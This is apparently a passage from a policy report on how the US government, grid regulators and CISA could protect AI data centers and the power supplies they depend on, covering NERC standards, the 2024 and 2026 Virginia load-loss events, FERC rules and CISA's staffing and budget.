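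Congress came closer to a binding requirement in the 2026 defense authorization act, which ordered the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover cybersecurity, physical protection, insider threats, tampering and theft, and the department must then put it into its contract rules. The department was due to update Congress by June 2026 but does not appear to have published a finished framework. Once in force, the rules could push AI companies to improve their security, at least for systems they sell to the military.

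Congress has not finished the 2027 defense authorization act. The House passed its version on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version the week before over the war with Iran. The House bill would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's AI systems (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). These provisions concern the department's own technology and would not make it responsible for protecting commercial data centers.

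In mid-November the bill's future was still uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending.

### The Army's exercise at Fort Bragg

The Army's work on its own bases shows how the Defense Department can coordinate with civilian agencies without taking over from them. On May 14, 2026, the Army brought CISA, the Energy Department, the FCC, Duke Energy and others to Fort Bragg, North Carolina, to rehearse an attack on the base and its surroundings. DefenseScoop's *Facing growing threats, Army hosts Defense Critical Infrastructure summit* (2026) describes a scenario in which drones attacked while hackers disrupted a water treatment plant, making soldiers sick, and a city worker accidentally cut a fiber line needed for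 crisis communications. The drones carried explosives and targeted commercial electric stations on the base, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The scenario tested whether the base's main combat units could still deploy within 18 hours. The participants compared priorities and discussed which laws, rules and budgets would slow their response. The Army operates about 288 camps, posts and stations, most of which rely on private utilities. W. Jordan Gillis, the assistant secretary responsible for installations, said federal agencies and utilities kept "vastly uncoordinated lists" of critical assets. The Army plans to turn the lessons into a playbook for base commanders and is running a pilot program at 14 installations.

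CISA and the Army are continuing the work through the Homeland Defense Working Group, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience*. They plan to set recovery targets for the specific services the military needs, in line with Andersen's focus on functions. Andersen told Federal News Network that a bank's bulk payment system, for example, matters more in a crisis than a branch two blocks away. For a base, the equivalent might be the power feed to an airfield.

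The project is good evidence that a military customer can bring utilities and agencies together. Neither the Army nor CISA has published results, so it is too early to say whether the project has made Fort Bragg safer. *Secretary of the Army hosts Defense Critical Infrastructure Summit at Fort Bragg* (Northrup, 2026) names Duke Energy but no data center company. A commercial data center also has no one who can rank its customers the way a base commander can rank missions.

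The Army has not yet tested the harder problem of coordinated attacks on several installations at once, but Gillis said the next scenarios would include them. An exercise that added a large data center would also show whether the Army and the cloud company are counting on the same utility crews, fuel trucks and generators.

### Missiles and the value of hardening

Even the military may be unable to stop some threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles", which are very fast and can maneuver. They say burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage a buried data center. The paper cites no source for the missile claim or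 the cost estimate.

The missile claim is too strong if taken literally. In May 2023 a US-made Patriot battery in Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Russia calls hypersonic. But the Kinzhal follows a more predictable path than the newest gliding weapons, and the United States does not expect to field an interceptor designed to hit those in mid-flight until the 2030s. An attacker can also fire more missiles than a battery can stop. No American commercial data center is publicly known to have its own missile defenses, so the claim fairly describes their present position.

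Congress is considering $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned national missile defense system. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes the money as a step toward defending critical infrastructure against hypersonic and other missiles. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that House Democrats doubt the system is feasible. Even if it works, someone would have to decide which cities, bases and data centers to protect first.

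In the war with Iran, more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment, according to an Associated Press analysis cited by Newsweek. Putting a data center inside a military perimeter would therefore not guarantee its survival. The analysis does not show how many attacks the defenses stopped, so it cannot be used to judge how well they worked.

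Other kinds of hardening are still useful despite the limits of missile defense. A concrete wall may protect a transformer from rifle fire, though it will not stop a hypersonic missile. Spare equipment and a backup site in another region help after a missile strike, a fire or a breakdown. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, and the Army has too few for its existing commitments. Spending the same money on spare transformers and backup sites would probably protect more data centers against more likely threats.

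*Superintelligence Strategy* raises a different objection to heavy fortification. It argues that rival states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country a decisive advantage, and that this shared vulnerability discourages reckless attempts to get ahead. Making a training site nearly invulnerable could therefore alarm China and provoke an earlier attack. Hendrycks and his coauthors would build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and seek understandings not to fortify them. Their theory is untested and assumes that governments can judge a rival's progress accurately. Their objection does not apply to ordinary protection against criminals and extremists, whom the threat of sabotage by a rival state would not deter.

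### Control, cost and civilian users

A larger military role could make civilian customers less safe. Under the law of war, a building that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran used similar reasoning to justify its strikes on Amazon's data centers. A hospital whose computer systems run in the same data center as a military system may therefore face a risk it did not choose. This is a good reason to put the most important military work in separate facilities, even though shared ones are cheaper.

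Owners also worry about control. A government that pays for guards and air defenses may want a say in who enters the building, which foreign customers the company serves and whose computing gets priority in a crisis. The president's power to impose such terms has limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Contracts are a more acceptable way to set terms, because the company can negotiate them or turn down the work.

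Taxpayers have little reason to buy fences and security staff for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can afford their own. Taxpayers have more reason to pay for protection against a foreign military, which no company should have to fight alone. The case for public money is also stronger for the small utilities that serve the data centers than for these companies, because many of the utilities cannot afford the protection that a military customer might need.

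The Defense Department would also put its own missions first. A data center that supports troop deployments would get help before one that runs emergency dispatch for a large city, and a campus that trains AI models might come ahead of both if officials saw AI development as a race with China. Congress could limit this risk by funding the department to protect only sites it can tie to a specific defense mission. CISA and the Energy Department would still need enough money to protect the data centers and power lines that civilians depend on.

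## The case for working through utilities and electricity regulators

The companies that run the high-voltage grid already have a security regulator, which data centers lack. In 2008 FERC approved the first of NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which require those companies to control access to their most important computers and substations. Utilities also share threat warnings through a common center and practice responding to attacks together every two years. Building on this system would give data centers binding rules, which CISA cannot impose, without creating a new sector. FERC and NERC began moving in that direction in 2026, but their aim was to stop data centers from destabilizing the grid, and none of the new rules requires data centers to keep out intruders.

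### What the CIP standards require

A company generally has to register with NERC if it performs one of the jobs that keep the grid running, such as planning transmission, balancing supply and demand, or operating power plants (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects*, 2026). In most cases the rules cover equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more. The company must identify the computers that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or someone misused them, then rank them by the importance of the equipment they control.

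| Rank | Typical equipment | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Control centers that direct large parts of the grid | The full set of rules, with the strictest version of several |
| Medium impact | Plants of at least 1,500 megawatts, the most important substations, and control centers that run at least 1,500 megawatts of generation | Most of the same rules |
| Low impact | Other registered bulk power equipment | A basic plan for limiting access and responding to incidents |

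Small changes in a company's business can alter its duties. Firestone's *Understanding NERC Impact Ratings and Compliance Timing for Generation Control Facilities* gives the example of an office that runs 18 plants too small to count as part of the bulk system and one that does count. The standards do not treat the office as a control center until it takes over a second qualifying plant.

For high and medium systems, the company must run background checks on people who have access, train them, and separate control networks from other networks. It must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, keep a tested recovery plan, and report serious cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them.

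The supply chain standard requires utilities to assess the risk of buying from a vendor. They must plan for how the vendor will disclose security weaknesses, how to verify that software is genuine, and how to control the vendor's remote access. The standard applies to utilities, not vendors, so a utility can comply even if a vendor refuses the contract terms the utility asked for.

The physical security standard, which followed the Metcalf shooting, covers only the most important transmission substations and their control centers. Owners must study whether losing a substation could destabilize the wider grid, have an outside expert check the study, and then write a protection plan for any substation whose loss could do so. A substation that feeds one AI campus might not need a plan, because losing it would black out the campus but not destabilize the wider grid. In 2023, after the Moore County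 shootings, NERC advised FERC against extending the standard to more substations.

NERC's rules can take years to address a threat. In January 2023 FERC told NERC to require monitoring inside control networks, which could reveal hackers who had already got past the perimeter. FERC approved the resulting standard in June 2025, and the first companies do not have to comply until 2028, about five years after FERC's order. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years.

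### Audits and fines

Six regional organizations carry out most of NERC's audits. Companies also report many of their own violations, partly because self-reporting can reduce the penalty. NERC sends proposed penalties to FERC, which can review them. Federal law allows fines of more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but most are far smaller.

The largest known fine for breaking the security rules was $10 million, in 2019, for 127 violations. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, whose annual revenue exceeded $20 billion. A fine of that size would not change such a company's finances, but it can embarrass executives, and state regulators may refuse to let the company charge customers for it. Government ownership can weaken this threat, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that FERC could not fine federal power agencies.

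It is hard to tell how much safer NERC's standards have made the grid. No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States, but that may be as much because foreign governments have held back as because of the standards. The standards do at least ensure that someone outside a power company checks its basic defenses.

### Where the standards stop

Congress excluded local distribution from NERC's authority, and states' security requirements for distribution lines vary. In 2024 the Energy Department and the national association of state utility commissioners published a common set of cybersecurity practices for distribution utilities, but each state decides whether to require them. Many of the small water plants and telephone exchanges that data centers rely on get their power from distribution lines.

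Data centers have remained outside NERC regulation more by habit than by law. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) explains that regulators have required grid companies to plan for customers' demand rather than regulating the customers themselves.

That habit made sense when customers were small and switched off at different times. A control center that runs 1,500 megawatts of power plants must meet the medium-impact security rules. In July 2024, data centers drawing a total of 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid almost at once, yet none of them had any duties under the standards.

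### How 1,500 megawatts left the grid in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults, such as a branch brushing a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, and the switches at the two ends tried three times each, not always at the same time, so the line had six faults in 82 seconds.

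According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the utility's equipment worked as designed and cleared each fault in less than a tenth of a second. But during the faults, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, which is too low for computers to run.

Data centers protect themselves against voltage dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which instantly switch the servers to batteries. After a single short dip, many of these systems return the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to reconnect those by hand. Some data centers also count the dips, because several in a short time can mean the grid is unreliable. When that happens, their controls move the site to backup power and keep it there until someone switches it back.

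The repeated attempts to restore the line set off these counters. About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid in a single step and stayed off for hours. The data centers had disconnected themselves to protect their own servers, without any action by the utility, and grid operators had no warning that so many would do so together.

Power plants were now producing more electricity than customers were using, so their generators sped up slightly. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Because less power was flowing through the lines, voltage also rose, peaking at 7 percent above normal. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, devices that keep voltage up when demand is heavy.

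Neither rise endangered the grid that evening. NERC was concerned about the risk as data centers grew, because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not of so much demand. It also warned that many data centers reconnecting at once without coordinating with grid operators could cause trouble.

### A larger drop in 2026

The warning proved sound two years later. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts began switching to backup power. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid too. Total demand on the grid that PJM operates in all or part of 13 states fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or almost 4 percent. It was the largest event of this kind PJM had experienced.

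Grid operators restored the balance in nine minutes, well within NERC's 30-minute limit, and no serious harm followed. But the second wave is a bad sign, because the first group's protective disconnection had disturbed the other data centers. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, whose equipment also cut out during minor disturbances.

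Nobody attacked the grid in either event. The data centers kept their servers running, so from the owners' point of view the backup systems succeeded. But regulators want data centers to "ride through" a brief dip in voltage, meaning stay connected to the grid until it passes. That would also help after sabotage, since damaging a line can cause the same kind of dip as a failed part. However, a ride-through rule only governs how equipment behaves during a disturbance, so it would not prevent someone from hacking the computers that control the equipment or shooting at a substation.

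### NERC's new rules for data centers

NERC's first steps were advisory. In September 2025 it issued an alert on large loads, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. On May 4, 2026, it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including better computer models of data centers, tests before a site connects, recording devices and direct lines of communication. Companies had to report their progress by August 3 but faced no penalty for declining to act, and none of the seven actions concerned cyber or physical security.

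Two of the alert's actions could still be useful for security. Grid planners should ask what each data center is for, such as AI training, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary storage, and review their studies when a site changes to a very different use. A utility deciding which customers are critical, as CI Fortify asks it to, would need much the same information. It would also need to know which public services depend on the site, but the alert does not request that information.

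On July 16 all five FERC commissioners voted to order NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads" by December 31, along with rules on which companies must register. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said NERC's own schedule was now "not optional," according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

NERC has narrowed the group of companies it would register. The alert described a draft that covered sites of 20 megawatts or more, connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. By October the proposal applied to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The higher threshold exempts smaller businesses, but several 45-megawatt data centers close together could drop as much load as a large campus.

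In August NERC also replaced its single category of registrant with separate categories for owners and operators, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The change suits an industry in which one company often owns the building and another runs it.

NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). FERC does not appear to have ruled on them yet. In July, Uptime Intelligence's *UII Update 511* (2026) listed three draft standards, which covered modeling data, communications with grid operators, and electrical protection. Uptime, which advises data center owners, saw some tension in basing the standards on rules for power plants.

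The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Does it cover security? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's May alert | In effect, without penalties | No |
| First standards and registration rules for data centers | Before FERC | Drafts covered data, communications and electrical protection |
| National ride-through rules | Expected in 2027 | No |
| NERC's plan for further data center standards | Due March 1, 2027 | It could, but FERC has left the contents open |
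| FERC's rules for connecting large loads | Grid operators' proposals before FERC | No |
| CIP standards | In force for grid companies | Yes, but they do not cover data centers that only consume power |

Registration would not automatically bring a data center under the CIP standards, because each standard lists the kinds of company it covers. NERC would have to add data centers to a standard's list, and FERC would have to approve the change. Registration would still remove the biggest practical obstacle, since NERC would know who the companies were and could already audit them. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warns developers that registration would expose them to a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC.

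### FERC's rules for connecting large customers

The second federal effort concerns how data centers connect to the grid, which state commissions have traditionally regulated (Mayer Brown, *FERC Large-Load Interconnection Preliminary Rulemaking*, 2025). In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider taking over regulation of large-load connections to the interstate grid and to finish by the end of April 2026.

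FERC took a narrower course on June 18, 2026, when it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) suggests that this method carries less risk of litigation than a national rule. But the orders do not apply to utilities outside the six regions, as Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* notes, so they leave out much of the Southeast. FERC also lacks jurisdiction over most of Texas on this question.

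FERC asked grid operators how they study requests, who pays for upgrades, how to treat data centers built beside power plants, what to offer customers who can cut their demand, and how to study the plants that serve them. It did not ask about security. The operators had filed their answers by the start of December, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the answers share many tools but do not form a national system.

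Some of the proposals could help in an attack. PJM would let data centers connect sooner if they agreed to cut demand within five minutes of being told to, which would make it easier for the grid operator to deal with a damaged substation. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and end the service after a second. It also filed ride-through provisions in response to the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

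PJM has already started a registry of very large customers. FERC approved the registry but rejected a plan that could have forced new large customers without enough power of their own to shut down first in an emergency, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The commission said states should decide who loses power first. Commissioner David Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he left that rule to the states. A state that wants to write one will need someone to decide which data centers have critical functions.

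### The coordinating council, the information center and GridEx

Electric companies deal with the government through an unusually senior forum, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, which consists mainly of utility chief executives and the heads of their trade associations. It represents private, city-owned and cooperative utilities. Its members meet officials from the Energy Department, DHS and the White House, and they can commit their companies' crews and money. After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, the council set up a program for utilities to lend one another cybersecurity staff in an emergency.

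NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which collects reports of attacks and suspicious activity and sends warnings to its members. The center does not share voluntary reports with NERC's enforcement staff, so that members will report candidly. It also helps manage an Energy Department program that places sensors on the networks of participating utilities. Government analysts compare the sensor data with classified intelligence, which a utility could not do itself.

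Every two years since 2011, the center has held GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and agencies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. Staff take part from their normal workplaces, while executives and senior officials separately discuss the decisions they would face. The eighth exercise was in November 2025. GridEx covers a much larger area than the Army's exercise at Fort Bragg and happens on a regular schedule. However, participation is voluntary, and no regulator grades the participants.

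These bodies are a good foundation because utilities already use them. Their members know substations and fuel supplies better than they know cloud computing, so data center companies would have to join as full participants. A GridEx scenario could then require a utility and a cloud company to agree, hour by hour, on which buildings keep power.

### Project Armor and small utilities

The Energy Department both advises on protection and helps pay for it. Project Armor, a five-year program run by its cybersecurity office, is meant to harden important energy sites through assessments and through cyber and physical upgrades, according to MeriTalk (2026). The office released a strategy for its wider plans in April. Andrew McClure, whom the department chose in late July to lead the office, has 32 programs to manage. MeriTalk reported that he said "Nobody's coming to save us" at a September conference,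 where he asked security companies for more help.

Project Armor is too new to judge, and its value to AI will depend on which sites the department chooses. A substation that feeds several data centers would be a sensible candidate. So would a small nearby utility that powers the pumps supplying cooling water to a cluster of data centers.

Small utilities have the weakest defenses and often the lightest rules. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, uses Energy Department money to assess its members' office networks and control systems and awards ratings of gold, platinum or diamond. S&P Global (2026) reports that the association extended the summer deadline so more utilities could apply. The 2021 infrastructure law also authorized $250 million over five years for the cybersecurity of rural and municipal utilities.

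An assessment can find problems faster than a town utility can fix them. The White House's Gold Eagle initiative, announced in July 2026, aims to use advanced AI models to find software weaknesses and warn the affected companies. Michael Coe, the association's vice president for security, said repairs would have to come just as quickly. A utility with two IT staff may be unable to keep up, and it cannot always stop its equipment to install a patch.

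### Replacing a large transformer

Even a well-run utility cannot quickly replace a large transformer. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and a single unit can weigh hundreds of tons and may need a special railcar to move it. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel that advises the president, cited waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. The average wait for all transformers had more than doubled since 2021. New data centers have added to the demand, which has made the power supply they depend on slower to repair.

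Utilities have some protection against delays in replacing transformers. One industry agreement requires members to sell spare transformers to a company that loses its own to terrorism, if the president declares an emergency. A separate company, Grid Assurance, stores spares for its subscribers. Both arrangements were designed for utilities, so a data center that owns its substation may need its own spare, which must match the site's voltage and layout.

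The Federal Power Act lets NERC's standards cover the security and operation of the grid, but the standards may not require anyone to build new transmission or generation, even as backup. A second line to an important data center therefore depends on a utility's plan, a state's decision or the customer's willingness to pay for it.

### Who pays

A utility owned by shareholders usually recovers its security spending from customers. The state commission reviews the cost of local equipment, and FERC oversees charges for interstate transmission. If the regulators agree that a wall or a spare transformer was a reasonable purchase, the utility can add its cost to rates and earn a return on it. FERC has offered extra financial incentives for some cybersecurity spending since 2023. City-owned and cooperative utilities have no shareholders, so local residents pay the cost, while independent power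 plants must recover it through market prices.

Working through utilities and electricity regulators can produce steady funding, which federal programs often lack. It can also make households pay to protect a technology company's data center. Regulators may struggle to tell whether the spending is justified, because utilities will want to keep the details of their defenses out of public hearings.

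Grid operators have sent FERC proposals for dividing the cost of grid upgrades between large users and other customers. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, would cap other customers' share of the upgrades for each new connection point at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. If a 300-megawatt campus needed $60 million of upgrades, other customers would pay at most $25 million, and the campus would owe the remaining $35 million over as long as 40 years. New England's proposal would charge the large user directly and add a fee for leaving early.

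Those rules deal with grid capacity, but states could apply the same principle to security. A data center that wants a stronger fence around its substation would pay for it. If the substation also serves a hospital and a town, the utility could divide the cost among all three. The hardest case is a site that the federal government wants to protect for military reasons, because local customers should not have to subsidize national defense.

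### Servers and fiber

The main weakness of this approach is that it protects only a data center's power supply. Electricity rules would not have prevented the October 2025 Amazon outage, because the machines had power throughout. They also would not stop someone from cutting a fiber cable or stealing an AI model. WilmerHale warns that foreign adversaries could put surveillance malware on servers, cooling systems and building-management systems.

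Computing security is developing separately. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies, published a draft on protecting the computing environment in AI data centers and took comments until late September. The draft treats security as a duty shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but emphasizes operators most. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft is voluntary for private companies but could later be included in government contracts. Carriers and the FCC remain responsible for fiber.

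NERC could do part of this work by setting rules for securing the systems that manage power and cooling at large data centers. If hackers took over those systems at several sites, the sudden change in demand could disturb the grid, so such rules would fit NERC's legal purpose. That purpose doesn't cover protecting trained models or customers' files, because their theft has no effect on the supply of electricity. Congress would have to give that job to another agency or rewrite the Federal Power Act. NERC's staff are mostly experts on the grid, so they would be an odd choice for it.

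## Does CISA have the staff, money and forums to coordinate?

Supporters of a new data center sector mostly want CISA to lead it. Andersen, who would keep the existing sectors, expects CISA to find the most important systems and persuade other agencies to help protect them. Both plans depend on CISA having enough staff and a legal way to consult companies as a group. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, and for sixteen months it had no general framework for confidential meetings with industry councils. It can still run a focused program such as CI Fortify, but it would probably need more people to trace the power, water and fiber supplies of every large data center.

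### Staff and leadership

Montgomery told Congress in April 2026 that 40 percent of the jobs in CISA's key mission areas were vacant, a figure he attributed to the agency's own assessment. By November, CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. The vacancy rate is a poor measure of the agency's recovery because it falls when the government abolishes empty jobs as well as when it fills them. Montgomery also said CISA was working at less than half its capacity, a larger shortfall than either staffing figure suggests.

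The staff losses fell heavily on the people who coordinate. Montgomery cited press reports that CISA had cut the staff of its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which managed relations with companies and other partners, by as much as 95 percent in 2025. New employees would need time to learn whom to call at a utility or a cloud company.

A smaller CISA can still warn an industry quickly. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan said that in July 2026 the agency found a threat to water systems and sent people to brief those affected, including officials in her state. She gave the example while arguing against cuts to the programs that provide such warnings. Finding out which data centers share a substation takes longer and requires companies to hand over information they usually keep private.

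The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Senator Rick Scott of Florida opposed President Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, reportedly over a canceled Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard, and the White House withdrew the nomination on April 27, 2026. Andersen remains acting director. On November 9 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*.

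LoSapio's confirmation hearing on November 19 lasted less than an hour, and he gave only general answers about how he would run the agency (Geller 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). He also denied that the events of January 6, 2021, were an attack on the Capitol. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold prevents a quick vote, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so CISA may begin a third year without a confirmed director.

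As acting director, Andersen launched CI Fortify, replaced the old industry councils and published a strategy, so Montgomery's claim that CISA could not carry out the administration's cyber strategy without a confirmed director is too strong. But an acting director is in a weaker position to bargain with the Energy Department, and companies may hesitate to rely on commitments that a new director could drop.

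### The budget

Montgomery put the White House's proposed fiscal 2027 cut to CISA at $707 million, while MeriTalk reported in November that it was $385 million and about 867 jobs. The figures probably differ because they are measured from different budgets. In January 2026, negotiators in Congress agreed to give CISA $2.6 billion for fiscal 2026, about $300 million less than it then had, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). That reduction would explain most of the $322 million difference.

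The dates support this explanation. The White House released its 2027 request on April 3, and the 2026 DHS spending act became law on April 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Montgomery testified the day before the act became law, so he could not have measured the cut against it. On either account, CISA would have a little over $2 billion.

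The same request includes the 65 percent cut to stakeholder engagement that Montgomery described, which would remove $58 million and leave about $31 million. He said the request would also halve the budget for CISA's risk management work. These cuts are proposals, but the staff losses have already happened.

Congress has been less willing to shrink the agency. The January agreement set aside $20 million for hiring, divided equally among threat hunting, vulnerability management, federal network monitoring, security programs and security advisors. The advisors work directly with infrastructure owners, so their $4 million share could help utilities and data centers. None of the $20 million was specifically for stakeholder engagement.

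As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a 2027 budget for CISA. A temporary law keeps most federal spending near 2026 levels through December 11. The House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its homeland security bill on November 12, but it is only a starting point for negotiation. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the committee next year, wants another temporary law so that the new Democratic majority can shape the final bills. Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

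Funding talks had stalled by late November, and another shutdown was becoming more likely, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). DHS had already gone through a partial shutdown that began on February 14 (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). LoSapio told senators that a lapse in funding would be "catastrophic" and compared it to calling 911 and getting no answer. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* reported that CISA would keep operating in a shutdown, though past ones have hindered its work. Coordination would probably suffer first, because exercises and planning meetings are easier to postpone than emergency response.

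### The case for a smaller agency

The administration argues that a smaller CISA could concentrate on defending federal networks and protecting critical infrastructure. CISA nominee LoSapio told senators, "I don’t necessarily believe more money means more security." He promised to find the gaps in the agency and return to Congress if it needed more funding (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

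CISA could drop its election security work without making any data center less safe. Andersen's plan to concentrate on the systems whose loss would do the most harm also needs fewer people than serving every company equally. But the proposed cuts also affect critical infrastructure protection and stakeholder engagement, and his plan needs both. CISA cannot identify the most important systems if too few employees talk to the companies that run them.

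Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people CISA needs. Congress ordered a study in the 2021 defense authorization act, but the Biden administration worked on it for three years without finishing. In September 2026 House Democrats introduced a bill requiring a new workforce assessment. John Katko, formerly the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, used to say that CISA should have a $5 billion budget, more than twice what the White House now proposes, but without the study, little evidence supports either figure.

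### What the old partnership council did

Money and staff alone would not have been enough for CISA to coordinate in 2025, because it had also lost its main legal means of consulting companies as a group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires an agency that sets up a group of outside advisers to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public, balance the membership and keep public records. Those rules make lobbying more visible, but they are poorly suited to a meeting where a utility explains which of its substations would be hardest to replace.

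Congress let DHS exempt some advisory groups from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and in 2006 DHS used that power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Under CIPAC, the sector coordinating councils and their government counterparts could meet privately and at short notice, choose members for their expertise, and make joint recommendations. The public could still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, as a former CISA official explained in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

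The government renewed CIPAC's charter in November 2024, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Four months later Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the council as part of a wider removal of advisory bodies. Montgomery testified that industry leaders canceled meetings afterward. The oil and natural gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored the legal protections, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

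Companies could still speak to CISA individually and work with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the Energy Department's Energy Threat Analysis Center and NSA's collaboration center. The electric industry also held its GridEx exercise in November 2025. The former CISA official argued that none of these replaced the regular meetings at which an industry and the government agreed on common advice. The main loss was therefore joint planning, which is what a data center and its power company most need from the government.

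### ANCHOR-CI

On July 1, 2026, DHS created the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) to replace CIPAC. CISA manages it. The Secretary of Homeland Security can extend its initial two-year term, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the exemption as a key difference between them. The larger changes are in the kinds of council and who chooses their members.

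| Council | Purpose | Possible use for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Advises on one of the sixteen sectors | Cloud companies could join the council for information technology or communications |
| Cross-sector | Deals with threats and dependencies shared by several sectors | Data centers could plan with their power, water and fiber suppliers |
| Industry | Represents industries that do not fit neatly into one sector | Cloud companies, landlords and AI developers could agree on common advice |
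| Regional | Deals with risks in one part of the country | Data centers and utilities in Northern Virginia could prepare for a shared outage |

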